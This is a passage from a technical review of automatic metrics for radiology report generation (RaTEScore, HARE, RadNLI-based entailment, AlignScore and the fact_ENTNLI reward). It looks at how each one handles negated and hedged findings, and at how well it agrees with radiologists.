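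On the full hand-labelled test set, the recogniser reached an F1 of 0.571, with precision of 0.567 and recall of 0.575. RadGraph's extractor scored above 0.9 on both present and absent findings in MIMIC-CXR, but the comparison is unfair to RaTEScore because its recogniser has to handle many more kinds of scan, and almost three quarters of its test sentences come from Radiopaedia, which has unusual cases. Some errors may also be harmless, such as starting a phrase one word too late. Zhao and colleagues give no breakdown by type, so the share of errors that involve polarity is unknown. When the recogniser gives a denied finding and an asserted one the same type, the metric treats the reversal as a perfect match.

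Another weakness is that RaTEScore pairs entities by name alone. Suppose the reference reads "Left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion", and the recogniser extracts the sides separately from the effusions. The reference then has two "pleural effusion" entities, one asserted and one negated, with identical vectors. The formula could pair the candidate's asserted effusion with the negated one in the reference, so even an exact copy could lose credit. A candidate that swaps the sides would produce the same list of entities as an exact copy and get the same score. RaTEScore would detect the swap only if the recogniser kept "left pleural effusion" together as one entity. RadGraph F1 misses the same swap.

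### Hedged findings have no type

The model card for the released recogniser, Zhao's *RaTE-NER-Deberta*, lists every label it can assign. Each of the five entity types has one label for the first word of an entity and another for the words that follow, and one more label covers text outside any entity. No label marks uncertainty, so the recogniser has to label the pneumonia in "possible pneumonia" as Disease or Non-Disease, or miss it.

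The table shows what follows if the reference reads "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" is the only entity in each report.

| Candidate | RaTEScore if the hedge counts as Disease | RaTEScore if the hedge counts as Non-Disease | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |
| No pneumonia | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first column is the more likely outcome, because "possible" is not a negative word. In that case, a candidate that drops the hedge loses no points, and neither does one that adds a hedge to a firm diagnosis. RadGraph F1 errs in the opposite direction by giving both candidates zero. If the recogniser included "possible" in the entity's name, the vectors would differ a little and the RaTEScore would fall slightly, but nobody has fitted the size of that drop to radiologists' views on uncertainty.

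Phrases such as "cannot be excluded" are riskier because they contain a negation but leave the finding open. A recogniser that treated the negation as a denial would label the finding absent. The metric would then apply the full penalty to a candidate report that asserted the finding and none to one that denied it.

Developers have adopted RaTEScore partly for its handling of negation. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that interprets X-rays and CT scans, and used RaTEScore to evaluate its reports because BLEU and ROUGE miss negation. To prepare their data, the researchers had a language model sort findings into present, absent, suspected and historical. RaTEScore cannot check whether the new model's reports keep suspected findings separate from present ones.

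### Agreement with radiologists

Zhao and colleagues first tested RaTEScore on ReXVal, where its Kendall's tau with the radiologists' error counts was 0.527, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1 and 0.511 for BERTScore. ReXVal has only 200 pairs of reports, so these differences are too small to rank the three metrics.

The RaTEScore paper then introduces RaTE-Eval, a benchmark built from MIMIC-IV reports, partly to correct for the effect of report length on error counts. In ReXVal, reports of fewer than 10 words commonly have no errors, while those of more than 25 words average over three.

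The first part of RaTE-Eval contains 2,215 pairs of sentences. Zhao and colleagues divided the reports into 49 groups by type of scan and body region and drew 25 reference sentences from each. They then used each of five metrics, including RaTEScore, to find the text most similar to each reference in a pool of 1,000 candidates. Two radiologists counted the errors in each pair, using ReXVal's six categories, and the errors that could have occurred. The rating is the number of actual errors divided by the number of possible errors, so one error in a sentence with two findings counts more than one error in a sentence with ten.

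RaTEScore's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.54, well above those of the other metrics. This figure may be slightly inflated, because Zhao and colleagues chose BioLORD over four other encoders for having the highest correlation on this same task. Correlations with the other encoders ranged from 0.368 to 0.519.

The second part contains 1,856 pairs of longer passages. Counting every error in a long report is difficult, so the radiologists estimated how much of the candidate's diagnosis was right on a scale from 0 to 5. A candidate with the wrong diagnosis gets 1 even if some of its negative statements match the reference. Correct negative statements therefore have little influence on the rating, although a false finding can still lower it.

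The next table shows these correlations alongside the results of the test on synonyms and opposites. SPICE and METEOR come from general language research. SPICE compares objects, attributes and relationships, and METEOR counts shared words while allowing for synonyms.

| Metric | Kendall's tau, ReXVal | Kendall's tau, RaTE-Eval passages | Synonym scored above opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.527 | 0.462 | 67.0% |
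| CheXbert vectors | 0.499 | 0.294 | 66.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.515 | 0.439 | 46.3% |
| METEOR | not given | 0.422 | 16.8% |
| SPICE | not given | 0.453 | 14.0% |
| BERTScore | 0.511 | 0.413 | 14.0% |
| BLEU | 0.462 | 0.289 | 11.9% |

SPICE scores correlate with the radiologists' judgments almost as well as RaTEScore's do, yet in 86% of cases SPICE scores the opposite at least as high as the synonym. The CheXbert vectors have one of the weakest correlations but one of the best results on opposites. A metric can evidently correlate well on these benchmarks with very little sensitivity to polarity. RaTEScore's lead on the passages is therefore evidence that it measures overall quality well, but only weak evidence that it handles negation well.

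### Synonyms against opposites

The last column comes from the only part of RaTE-Eval that tests polarity directly. For this part, Mixtral rewrote 847 short texts, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' example, "The appendix is well visualized and air-filled" becomes "The appendix is seen and contains gas" in the synonymous version and "The appendix is poorly visualized and not air-filled" in the opposite version.

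RaTEScore's 67.0% is far better than BLEU and BERTScore, and it shows that a separate polarity label helps. But guessing would give 50%, and the metric still fails on one text in three, even though the texts are short and the rewriter had instructions to reverse the whole meaning. Its lead over CheXbert is three or four texts out of 847 and could easily be chance.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the CheXbert figure as the cosine between the internal vectors that CheXbert produces for the two texts, so it does not show how well a comparison of the 14 labels would do. Label matching would probably do worse here, because most of the texts concern parts of the body other than the chest, and two texts without any label on the list would get the same score.

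A metric passes this test if it scores the synonymous version higher, by any margin. It can fail by missing the reversal or by penalizing the synonyms too much. RadGraph F1's 46.3% is probably due largely to the second problem and to an extractor trained only on chest X-rays. RaTEScore could fail for either reason. Its penalty has no effect if the recogniser misses the reversal, and even a correct penalty can be smaller than the loss from distant synonyms. The opposites also include antonyms, such as "poorly" for "well", so the result does not measure success on negation words alone.

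Faulty rewrites are another possible explanation, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked for them in *RadSEM*. They discarded 248 of the 847 sets because a rewrite had failed or the text did not describe findings (for example, it discussed image quality). RaTEScore succeeded on 374 of the remaining 599, or 62.4%, so cleaner data did not improve its result. Yang and colleagues' own metric, which uses a language model to split reports into single statements and does not match contradictory ones, succeeded on 597. Their choice of which sets to discard may have favoured their metric a little, but GREEN, which uses a language model as judge, succeeded on 98.0%. Nearly all of the remaining reversals are therefore recognisable from the text, yet RaTEScore misranks more than a third of them.

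In a further experiment, they reversed more and more of a report's findings. RaTEScore ordered the versions only somewhat better than single-word BLEU, with rank correlations of 0.597 and 0.555 respectively.

None of these experiments tests hedges on their own. Mixtral was prompted to produce text with the same or opposite meaning, never the same finding with more or less certainty. Li and colleagues did include changes in certainty in their rewritten reports.

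### An adaptation for pathology

In *HARE*, Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to histopathology reports, which describe tissue seen under a microscope. They trained an entity recogniser on 1,465 annotated reports, with entity types such as anatomical site, diagnosis and the protein markers that help identify a tumour. Like RaTEScore, HARE scores each entity by its cosine similarity to the closest entity in the other report and combines both directions into an F1. It adds a second F1 for relations between entities, such as the link between a diagnosis and a phrase that describes it.

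HARE has no negative types and no penalty like $p$. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet explicitly handle negation, as in "no evidence of malignancy", or uncertainty, as in "cannot rule out invasion". Some hedges may still affect the score, because HARE also compares descriptions of a diagnosis, which include phrases such as "raises the possibility of".

To test HARE, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write 600 reports from images of tissue, which experts scored from 0 to 5, mainly on whether the diagnosis was right. Most of the reports scored 0, and excluding these left 231. On the remaining reports, HARE had a Pearson correlation of 0.606 with the expert scores. RaTEScore had 0.372, lower than both GREEN and a version of RadGraph F1. Part of the gap is due to vocabulary, since RaTEScore's recogniser was not trained on pathology reports. But HARE has no explicit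 treatment of polarity, and it still had the highest correlation of the nine metrics, even though "no evidence of malignancy" is often the most important sentence in a pathology report.

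## How entailment models compare two report sentences

RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore both depend on a model that picks out terms and gives each one a status. Natural language inference (NLI) compares whole sentences instead. An NLI model takes in two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a paper about inference in clinical trial text, defines entailment as the case where every situation that makes the premise true also makes the hypothesis true, and contradiction as the case where no situation makes both true. Any other pair is neutral.

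These pairs come from RadNLI, a set of chest X-ray sentences that experts labelled:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The cardiac silhouette is top normal. | The heart is not enlarged. | Entailment |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | No pleural effusion or pneumothorax is seen. | Contradiction |
| The pulmonary vasculature is normal. | There is no pulmonary edema. | Neutral |

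"Top normal" means at the upper limit of normal, so the first two sentences agree, even though only one contains a negation word and the only words they share are "the" and "is". In the third pair, normal blood vessels make fluid in the lungs less likely but do not rule it out.

In principle, an NLI model can handle negation in any wording because its design doesn't rely on particular negation words. Most such models process both sentences as one sequence, so they can relate each word to every other. They learn how words such as "no", "clear" and "resolved" affect the label from sentence pairs that people have labelled for meaning. In practice, how well a model handles negation depends on the pairs it was trained on.

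Existing metrics are poor at separating entailment from contradiction. In *Extracting and Encoding*, Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024) scored 336 entailment pairs and 424 contradiction pairs with each metric. They then calculated the probability that a random entailment pair would score higher than a random contradiction pair, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.537, BERTScore 0.559, CheXbert label comparison 0.592 and RadGraph F1 0.610. Nearly half the pairs concern change over time, such as improving versus worsening, so these figures do not measure polarity alone.

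### Why the order of the sentences matters

Contradiction holds in both directions, but entailment often holds in only one. "There is a pleural effusion" entails "There is a possible pleural effusion" if "possible" means the image does not rule it out. The reverse is neutral, because a patient with a possible effusion may not have one.

If a metric uses the reference as the premise and the candidate as the hypothesis, a candidate that adds a hedge to a firm finding is entailed and receives no penalty, while one that drops a hedge is neutral. Swapping the two reports reverses these results. To detect both changes, a metric has to check both directions and penalize neutral pairs as well as contradictions. Checking both directions also detects omissions, because testing only the candidate's sentences as hypotheses misses any finding the candidate leaves out.

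In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute an error score by splitting both reports into single findings and testing each finding against the whole of the other report. A candidate finding adds to the score if the reference report contradicts it or does not address it. A reference finding adds to the score only if the candidate report does not address it, so that a contradiction is not counted twice.

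Negation also reverses the direction of entailment between more and less detailed sentences. "Left pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion", but "no pleural effusion" entails "no left pleural effusion". A model that has learned only that the more detailed sentence entails the less detailed one will get negated sentences wrong.

### Six rules for making training pairs

*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses an NLI model to compute a training reward. Few labelled radiology pairs existed at the time, and the closest large dataset, MedNLI, had about 13,000 training pairs based on clinical notes. Miura, Zhang and colleagues therefore drew random sentence pairs from the MIMIC-CXR training reports and used six rules to label 6,000 pairs automatically.

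| Rule and number of pairs | Main condition | Example premise | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (2,000) | The hypothesis has no entity that the premise lacks | The heart is mildly enlarged. | The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged. |
| Contradiction (2,000) | The entities overlap and one sentence is negated | There are also small bilateral pleural effusions. | No pleural effusions. |
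| Neutral 1 (500) | The hypothesis adds an entity | There is no pulmonary edema or definite consolidation. | There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pulmonary edema. |
| Neutral 2 (500) | Same entities, opposite positions | Moreover, a small left pleural effusion has newly occurred. | Small right pleural effusion has worsened. |
| Neutral 3 (500) | Same types of entity, none shared | There is minimal bilateral lower lobe atelectasis. | The cardiac silhouette is moderately enlarged. |
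| Neutral 4 (500) | Same entities, but different words for normal, unchanged or clear | Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette. | Cardiomediastinal silhouette is unchanged. |

The entailment rule also requires that the sentences have a BERTScore of at least 0.7, that the hypothesis contain at least two entities, and that either both sentences or neither be negated. The contradiction rule keeps the first two of these conditions but drops the third. Its wording requires the hypothesis to contain all of the premise's entities, while its formula requires the premise to contain all of the hypothesis's. The example fits both versions because both sentences mention only pleural effusions.

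The rules make mistakes that a person would not. In the entailment example, a mildly enlarged heart does not imply a mildly to moderately enlarged one, and nothing in the premise supports "again". Words such as "left" do not seem to count as entities, since the second neutral rule treats left and right effusions as having the same entities. The entailment rule could therefore accept "no left pleural effusion" as proof of "no pleural effusion". The rules also appear to judge negation for whole sentences. If so, they could treat "Small pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" as negated and label it a contradiction of "Small pleural effusion".

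The similarity condition limits what the model can learn from the pairs about unusual wording. NegBio, which detects negation, works on the text of each sentence, and BERTScore gives higher scores to pairs with similar words. A pair such as "top normal" and "not enlarged" would probably fail the similarity test, so the model has to learn such equivalences elsewhere. Miura and colleagues had already trained their model, a version of BERT, on unlabelled radiology reports.

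For evaluation, Miura and colleagues released *RadNLI* in 2021, built from 480 sentence pairs in MIMIC-CXR's validation reports. A medical expert and a language-processing expert labelled each pair in both directions, and a second language-processing expert helped settle disagreements. The resulting 960 labelled pairs were split evenly into validation and test sets.

With MedNLI alone, the model's accuracy on the 480 test pairs was 53.3%. Adding the 6,000 rule-generated radiology pairs raised it to 77.8%, while accuracy on MedNLI's own test set fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. The starting figure of 53.3% is unusually low, however. According to Messina and colleagues, the 480 pairs include 102 entailments and 98 contradictions, which leaves 280 neutral pairs, so answering "neutral" every time would score 58.3%.

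The way Miura and colleagues chose the pairs partly explains this. They used another BERT model trained on MedNLI to label pairs, then selected an equal number with each of the three labels. If the 53.3% model also assigned each label a third of the time, it would have mislabeled at least 120 of the neutral pairs and scored at most 75%.

### Hedged sentences count as negated

One detail in Miura and colleagues' appendix affects hedges. A sentence counts as negated if NegBio finds a negation or if the entity extractor finds an uncertain entity. "Possible pleural effusion" and "No pleural effusion" would therefore both be negated, and "Pleural effusion" would not. If the sentences are similar enough to pass the other conditions, the rules give these labels:

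| Premise | Hypothesis | Label by meaning | Label from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Possible pleural effusion | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Possible pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Possible pleural effusion | No pleural effusion | Contradiction | Entailment |
| No pleural effusion | Possible pleural effusion | Contradiction | Entailment |

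Some readers would call the last two pairs neutral because an image can look doubtful when the patient has no effusion. The pairs are not entailments under either reading. A model that learned these labels would treat dropping a hedge as seriously as reversing a finding, and would accept a candidate that rules out an effusion the radiologist suspected.

This is an inference from the rules, and the trained model may behave differently. Miura and colleagues do not report how many of the 6,000 pairs contain a hedge. The two-entity condition excludes the shortest cases, such as "Possible pneumonia", and MedNLI's human-labelled pairs may have trained the model to handle hedges better. But the rules would not correct the error. The neutral rules also require both sentences to be negated or neither, so only the contradiction rule can pair a hedged finding with a firm one.

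### Later accuracy on RadNLI

Researchers have since raised the accuracy in several ways. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022) introduced CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text that was trained for inference on MedNLI alone. *Compositional Zero-Shot Domain Transfer with Text-to-Text Models* (2023) introduced DoT5, which learned inference from general English and vocabulary from radiology reports, then trained on sentence pairs it had generated. Messina and colleagues tested GPT-4 and trained a small model, CXRFE, on 169,025 pairs, 91% of them generated by GPT-4.

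| Model | Accuracy on the RadNLI test set |
|---|---|
| BERT, MedNLI only | 53.3% |
| CXR-BERT, MedNLI only | 65.2% |
| BERT, MedNLI and the rule-made pairs | 77.8% |
| DoT5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 82.3% |
| GPT-4, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 89.0% |
| CXRFE, trained for NLI | 89.8% |

CXRFE's result matters most for metrics because it shows that a small model can match GPT-4 on this task, so a metric can work without a large language model. Not all later work uses a model this accurate. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, used a RadNLI model with 80.0% accuracy to label about 200,000 generated sentences as correct or incorrect.

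Newer language models may do better than GPT-4, but faulty labels limit how much the test can show. Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*, examined 45 test pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the experts. They judged GPT-4 arguably right on 18. Of the other 27, 14 were errors involving radiology knowledge and 13 were errors of logic, including confusion about which sentence was supposed to entail the other.

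None of these papers reports accuracy separately for negated or hedged pairs. The closest breakdown is by whether a pair requires medical knowledge. The DoT5 paper classed 228 pairs as not requiring it, such as the pair whose hypothesis negates the left effusion, and 177 as requiring it, such as "top normal" against "not enlarged". It left out 75 unclear pairs. DoT5's F1, averaged over the three labels, was 86.4 on the first group and 70.1 on the second. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 93.5 and 78.9 in Liu and colleagues' test. Plain negation may therefore be the easier part of the task, though both groups contain many other kinds of pair.

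Even expert labels are debatable when sentences contain hedges. One premise in the test set describes opacities that "may represent atelectasis or infection", and the hypothesis reads "Minimal left basilar opacity suggests minor atelectasis". The experts labeled this pair entailment, so Liu and colleagues counted GPT-4's answer of neutral as a mistake. But neutral seems at least as defensible, because the premise leaves infection possible and does not call the opacity minimal.

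### AlignScore: from sentence pairs to whole texts

An NLI model compares short passages, so a metric also needs a way to combine its outputs over two full reports. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023 for checking generated text in general, does this in three steps, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe:

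1. It splits the source text, called the context, into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), and splits the text to be checked, called the claim, into sentences.
2. A model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence.
3. For each sentence, the metric keeps the highest probability over all chunks, then averages these over the sentences.

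With chunks $c_i$ and $n$ claim sentences $s_j$, the score is

$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, P(\text{aligned} \mid c_i, s_j)$$

The model scores a report with the reference as the context and the candidate as the claim. Suppose a candidate has ten sentences, nine with a probability of 0.98 and one reversed finding with 0.02, which average to a score of 0.88. One reversed finding can therefore lower the score by about a tenth, roughly twice the drop under BLEU or RadGraph F1 in a report of typical length, but the drop is still smaller in a long report.

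The formula uses only the probability of alignment, so a contradicted sentence and an unsupported one can score equally low. It also works in only one direction, so a candidate with only one sentence, if correct, can score close to 1 no matter how many findings it omits, unless the user also runs the metric with the reports swapped.

Zha and colleagues trained the model on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, information retrieval and summarization. They converted every example into a context, a claim and a label. Some labels mark a pair as aligned, contradictory or neutral, some only as aligned or not aligned, and others give a degree of similarity.

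Wang and colleagues found much of this data noisy. After cleaning it, they trained a better model on about a tenth as many examples. They also found that AlignScore could fail on small changes in names and numbers. It gave 0.965 to a claim that misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze". Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered the score from 0.981 to 0.021, though the meaning stayed the same. Errors like this could matter in reports that give measurements.

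General training can carry over to radiology better than the 53.3% from MedNLI might suggest. Huang and colleagues tested a DeBERTa model trained on general NLI data, which Wang and colleagues also used as their starting point. They gave it an original chest X-ray report as the premise and a single sentence, either unchanged or with an inserted error, as the hypothesis. For factual errors, including false negations, a random altered sentence had a 96.1% chance of getting a higher error score than a random unchanged one. That chance was only 61.8% for typos, repetition and similar-sounding words, so the model was not simply reacting to any edit. But the unchanged sentences were copied word for word from the premise, which makes them easy to recognise as correct, so the test does not show how often the model would reject a faithful paraphrase.

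## Using entailment as a training reward for report generators

In 2021, Miura and colleagues published a report generator trained with a reward that used their radiology NLI model. They wanted it to mention what the radiologist mentioned without contradicting the radiologist's report. Their first reward, fact_ENT, checks only for the mentions. Their second, fact_ENTNLI, adds the NLI model to check for contradictions.

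### Rewarding shared entities

To compute fact_ENT, a general clinical entity recogniser called Stanza extracts the anatomy and observations named in each report. Let $E_c$ be the candidate's entities and $E_r$ the reference's. Precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{e \in E_c} \delta(e, E_r), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|E_r|}\sum_{e \in E_r} \delta(e, E_c)$$

where $\delta(e, E)$ is 1 if $e$ is in $E$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

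These entities are not labeled as present or absent. If the reference reads "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the candidate "Pleural effusion and pneumothorax" names the same entities and scores 1. Training on fact_ENT therefore rewards a model for naming diseases that radiologists often mention, and does not penalize it for reporting a disease that the radiologist ruled out. Miura and colleagues added the NLI model to reduce this overestimation of disease.

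### Checking each entity's sentence

For every entity $e$ in either report, fact_ENTNLI works as follows:

1. Take the sentence $h$ that contains the entity.
2. Find the sentence $\hat{p}$ in the other report that has the highest BERTScore with $h$.
3. Give the NLI model $\hat{p}$ as the premise and $h$ as the hypothesis.
4. Replace $\delta$ with a credit $\phi$ that depends on the verdict:

$$\phi(e, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and } \text{NLI}(\hat{p}, h) \neq \text{contradiction} \\ 1 & \text{if } \text{NLI}(\hat{p}, h) = \text{entailment} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

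The metric then computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean as before. It runs the NLI model in both directions, with the candidate's sentences as the hypotheses for precision and the reference's sentences as the hypotheses for recall.

In Miura and colleagues' example, the radiologist wrote "There is no left pleural effusion" and a model wrote that the left-sided effusion had grown to moderate size. The two excerpts share only the entities "pleural" and "effusion", which gives a fact_ENT of 33.3 out of 100. Under fact_ENTNLI, those two entities get no credit in the model's text because the NLI model detects a contradiction. If no other entity in that text gets credit, precision and the score are both zero.

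### What the credit rule lets through

The rule is easier to judge as a table of credits:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other report names the entity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other report does not name it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the lower left cell, a paraphrased entity can earn credit without an exact match if the other report entails its sentence. Neither fact_ENT nor RadGraph F1 allows this. The right-hand column penalizes reversals, but it can also penalize correct entities because the verdict applies to the whole sentence. If the reference reads "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and the candidate reads "Small pleural effusion, no pneumothorax", a contradiction verdict also removes the credit for "pneumothorax", which the candidate got right.

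The main weakness is that a neutral label carries no penalty when both reports name the entity. One of the rules that generated the NLI training pairs labels a left and a right effusion as neutral, so a candidate report can put the effusion on the wrong side and still get full credit for "pleural" and "effusion".

Dropping a hedge should also count as neutral, so a candidate that changes "Possible pleural effusion" to "Pleural effusion" is not penalized if the NLI model classifies by meaning. However, the rules for the training pairs also group hedged sentences with negated ones, and a model that learned this grouping would behave quite differently. The next table gives the score in each case, assuming that "pleural" and "effusion" are the only entities.

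| Reference | Candidate | Score if the NLI model judges by meaning | Score if it learned the rules' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | 1 | 0 |
| Pleural effusion | Possible pleural effusion | 1 | 0 |
| Possible pleural effusion | No pleural effusion | 0 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | No pleural effusion | 0 | 0 |

Both versions catch the plain reversal in the last row. The first ignores changes between a hedge and an assertion, and the second treats a hedge as a denial. The trained model probably falls between the two. Neither version can penalize a dropped hedge partially and a reversal fully, because each entity's credit is either 0 or 1.

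Retrieval can also fail, because BERTScore selects the reference sentence with the most similar wording, which may not be about the same finding. For example, the reference might read "There is a small right pleural effusion. There is no left pleural effusion", and the candidate "There is a small left pleural effusion". The first reference sentence differs from the candidate by one word, so BERTScore would probably select it. The NLI model would then compare a right effusion with a left one and return neutral, and the candidate would get full credit for a finding that the radiologist denied.

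This could happen in Miura and colleagues' own example. Elsewhere they print a longer reference that contains the same sentence, "There is no left pleural effusion", along with "Large right pleural effusion is unchanged in size". The second sentence shares "pleural effusion", "is" and "in size" with the candidate's false claim about the left effusion. The candidate loses its credit through the contradiction only if BERTScore rates the first sentence as more similar to that claim.

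### Training on the reward

The generator combined an image network with a Transformer that wrote the findings section. It first learned to reproduce radiologists' text and then trained on the rewards using self-critical sequence training, a form of reinforcement learning that Delbrouck and colleagues later used with RadGraph. This method compares each sampled report's reward with a baseline, which is the reward of a second report that the model writes by choosing the most likely word at each step.

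The weights are also the same, at 0.495 each for BERTScore and the factual reward (fact_ENT or fact_ENTNLI) and 0.01 for the original text-prediction objective. Miura and colleagues included BERTScore partly to credit synonyms, such as "bilateral" for "left and right". They also hoped it would capture phrases such as "not excluded" that come long after the finding they qualify.

### Results in 2021

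Miura and colleagues tested the models on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR reports and 3,335 Open-i reports. They compared CheXbert labels for the usual five conditions and calculated precision and recall over the positive labels.

| Test set | Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | none | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 76.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
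| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore and fact_ENT | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore and fact_ENTNLI | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 77.1 |
| Open-i | none | 44.7 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 95.8 |
| Open-i | BERTScore | 47.7 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 95.9 |
| Open-i | BERTScore and fact_ENT | 44.0 | 53.5 | 48.3 | 95.5 |
| Open-i | BERTScore and fact_ENTNLI | 48.7 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 96.0 |

On MIMIC-CXR, adding the NLI model to the reward raised precision by 4.0 points and lowered recall by 8.1, leaving F1 unchanged. With 2,713 positive labels in the references, that means about 560 fewer false findings and 220 more missed ones. Miura and colleagues wanted the reduction in false findings, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a finding than to invent one.

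The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the reports improved, because most of the labels are negative. A model that never reported any of the five conditions would score 76.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 96.1% on Open-i, while the entailment-trained model scored 77.1% and 96.0%. F1 is a better measure here because accuracy mainly rewards not reporting conditions.

The abstract reports a gain of 22.1 points in F1 over R2Gen, the best earlier model, which scored 34.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The new architecture accounts for 10.1 of those points before any reinforcement learning, the BERTScore reward adds 10.2, and the factual reward, fact_ENT or fact_ENTNLI, adds only the last 1.8. On Open-i, the entailment-trained model performs almost the same as the one trained on BERTScore alone.

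The MIMIC-CXR results by condition show where the NLI model made a difference. In each pair of columns, the first figure is for the model trained with fact_ENT and the second is for the model trained with fact_ENTNLI.

| Condition | Precision, ENT | Precision, ENTNLI | Recall, ENT | Recall, ENTNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 37.9 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 34.3 | 37.5 | 81.3 | 61.3 |
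| Consolidation | 19.6 | 19.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Edema | 56.0 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 52.7 |
| Pleural effusion | 68.2 | 65.9 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

False reports of edema fell by about half, from roughly 350 to 180, while missed edema rose from about 190 to 310. Cardiomegaly followed a similar pattern, and the two conditions account for most of the net fall in false findings. Precision for pleural effusion, however, fell on both test sets, which is surprising because "no pleural effusion" is a stock phrase that should make contradictions easy to detect. Poor retrieval could be one reason, since reports often describe the left and right sides in separate, similar sentences, but nobody has tested this.

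Scoring the same reports with both rewards gives some evidence that the entailment-trained model learned to avoid contradictions. Reports from the fact_ENT model scored 39.5 on fact_ENT and 34.8 on fact_ENTNLI, so the NLI model's judgments lowered the score by a net 4.7 points. For the entailment-trained model, the difference was only 0.6 points. Training therefore reduced the net penalty from the NLI model, but this doesn't show that the NLI model identifies contradictions correctly.

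### As a metric, and in front of radiologists

Miura and colleagues also tested whether fact_ENTNLI could replace CheXbert where no reliable labeller exists. They calculated each metric's rank correlation with CheXbert-based accuracy, using reports from the model trained on BERTScore. The correlation was 0.255 for fact_ENTNLI, 0.196 for fact_ENT, 0.155 for BERTScore and 0.092 for BLEU. The order is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.255 is too weak for judging individual reports. CheXbert-based accuracy is itself an automatic metric and covers only five conditions, so the result does not show how well fact_ENTNLI agrees with radiologists.

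Two board-certified radiologists compared reports from R2Gen and a new model by Miura and colleagues on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies, choosing the report that was factually closer to the reference. They preferred the new model in 36.5% of judgments and R2Gen in 12.0%, and saw no difference in 51.5%. The new model was trained on BERTScore without a factual reward. Miura and colleagues chose it because it was the simplest of their models and expert evaluation is expensive, and they regard the result as weak support for the others. The result is not evidence for the NLI component, and neither is Delbrouck and colleagues' later comparison, in which radiologists preferred the RadGraph-trained model.

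### The edema that could not be excluded

In one of the errors that Miura and colleagues show, the entailment-trained model dropped a hedge. The radiologist wrote "Superimposed mild edema cannot be excluded", and the model wrote "There is mild pulmonary edema". The model trained on BERTScore alone made the opposite error, writing "There is no pulmonary edema".

If the NLI model judges by meaning, it labels the assertion neutral to the hedge, and the reward gives full credit because "edema" occurs in both reports. It might do so even if BERTScore selected the wrong reference sentence, as long as that sentence didn't contradict the assertion. A label comparison that counts uncertain findings as present would also accept the assertion. This example also doesn't support the hope that BERTScore would handle a doubt expressed at the end of a sentence.

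The entailment-trained model drops another hedge in an example that Miura and colleagues present as a success. The reference report includes "likely a trace left pleural effusion", but the model reports small effusions on both sides without qualification. The BERTScore model wrote the same sentence, so the NLI component did not cause the error. Two examples cannot show how often generators drop hedges, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to the reward. But a reward that gives full credit with or without the hedge does not train the generator to restore it.

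### Entailment as a filter

More recently, researchers have also used entailment to select among finished reports. Thomas and colleagues used a RadNLI model to label sentences written by the report generator MAIRA-2. They counted a sentence as correct only if at least one sentence in the radiologist's report entailed it. They counted both neutral and contradictory sentences as hallucinations.

Unlike fact_ENTNLI, this rule compares each sentence with every reference sentence, so it doesn't depend on BERTScore to find the right one, and it penalizes neutral verdicts. A candidate that drops a hedge should therefore fail, though one that adds a hedge should still pass. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also rejects true statements that the radiologist didn't write down.

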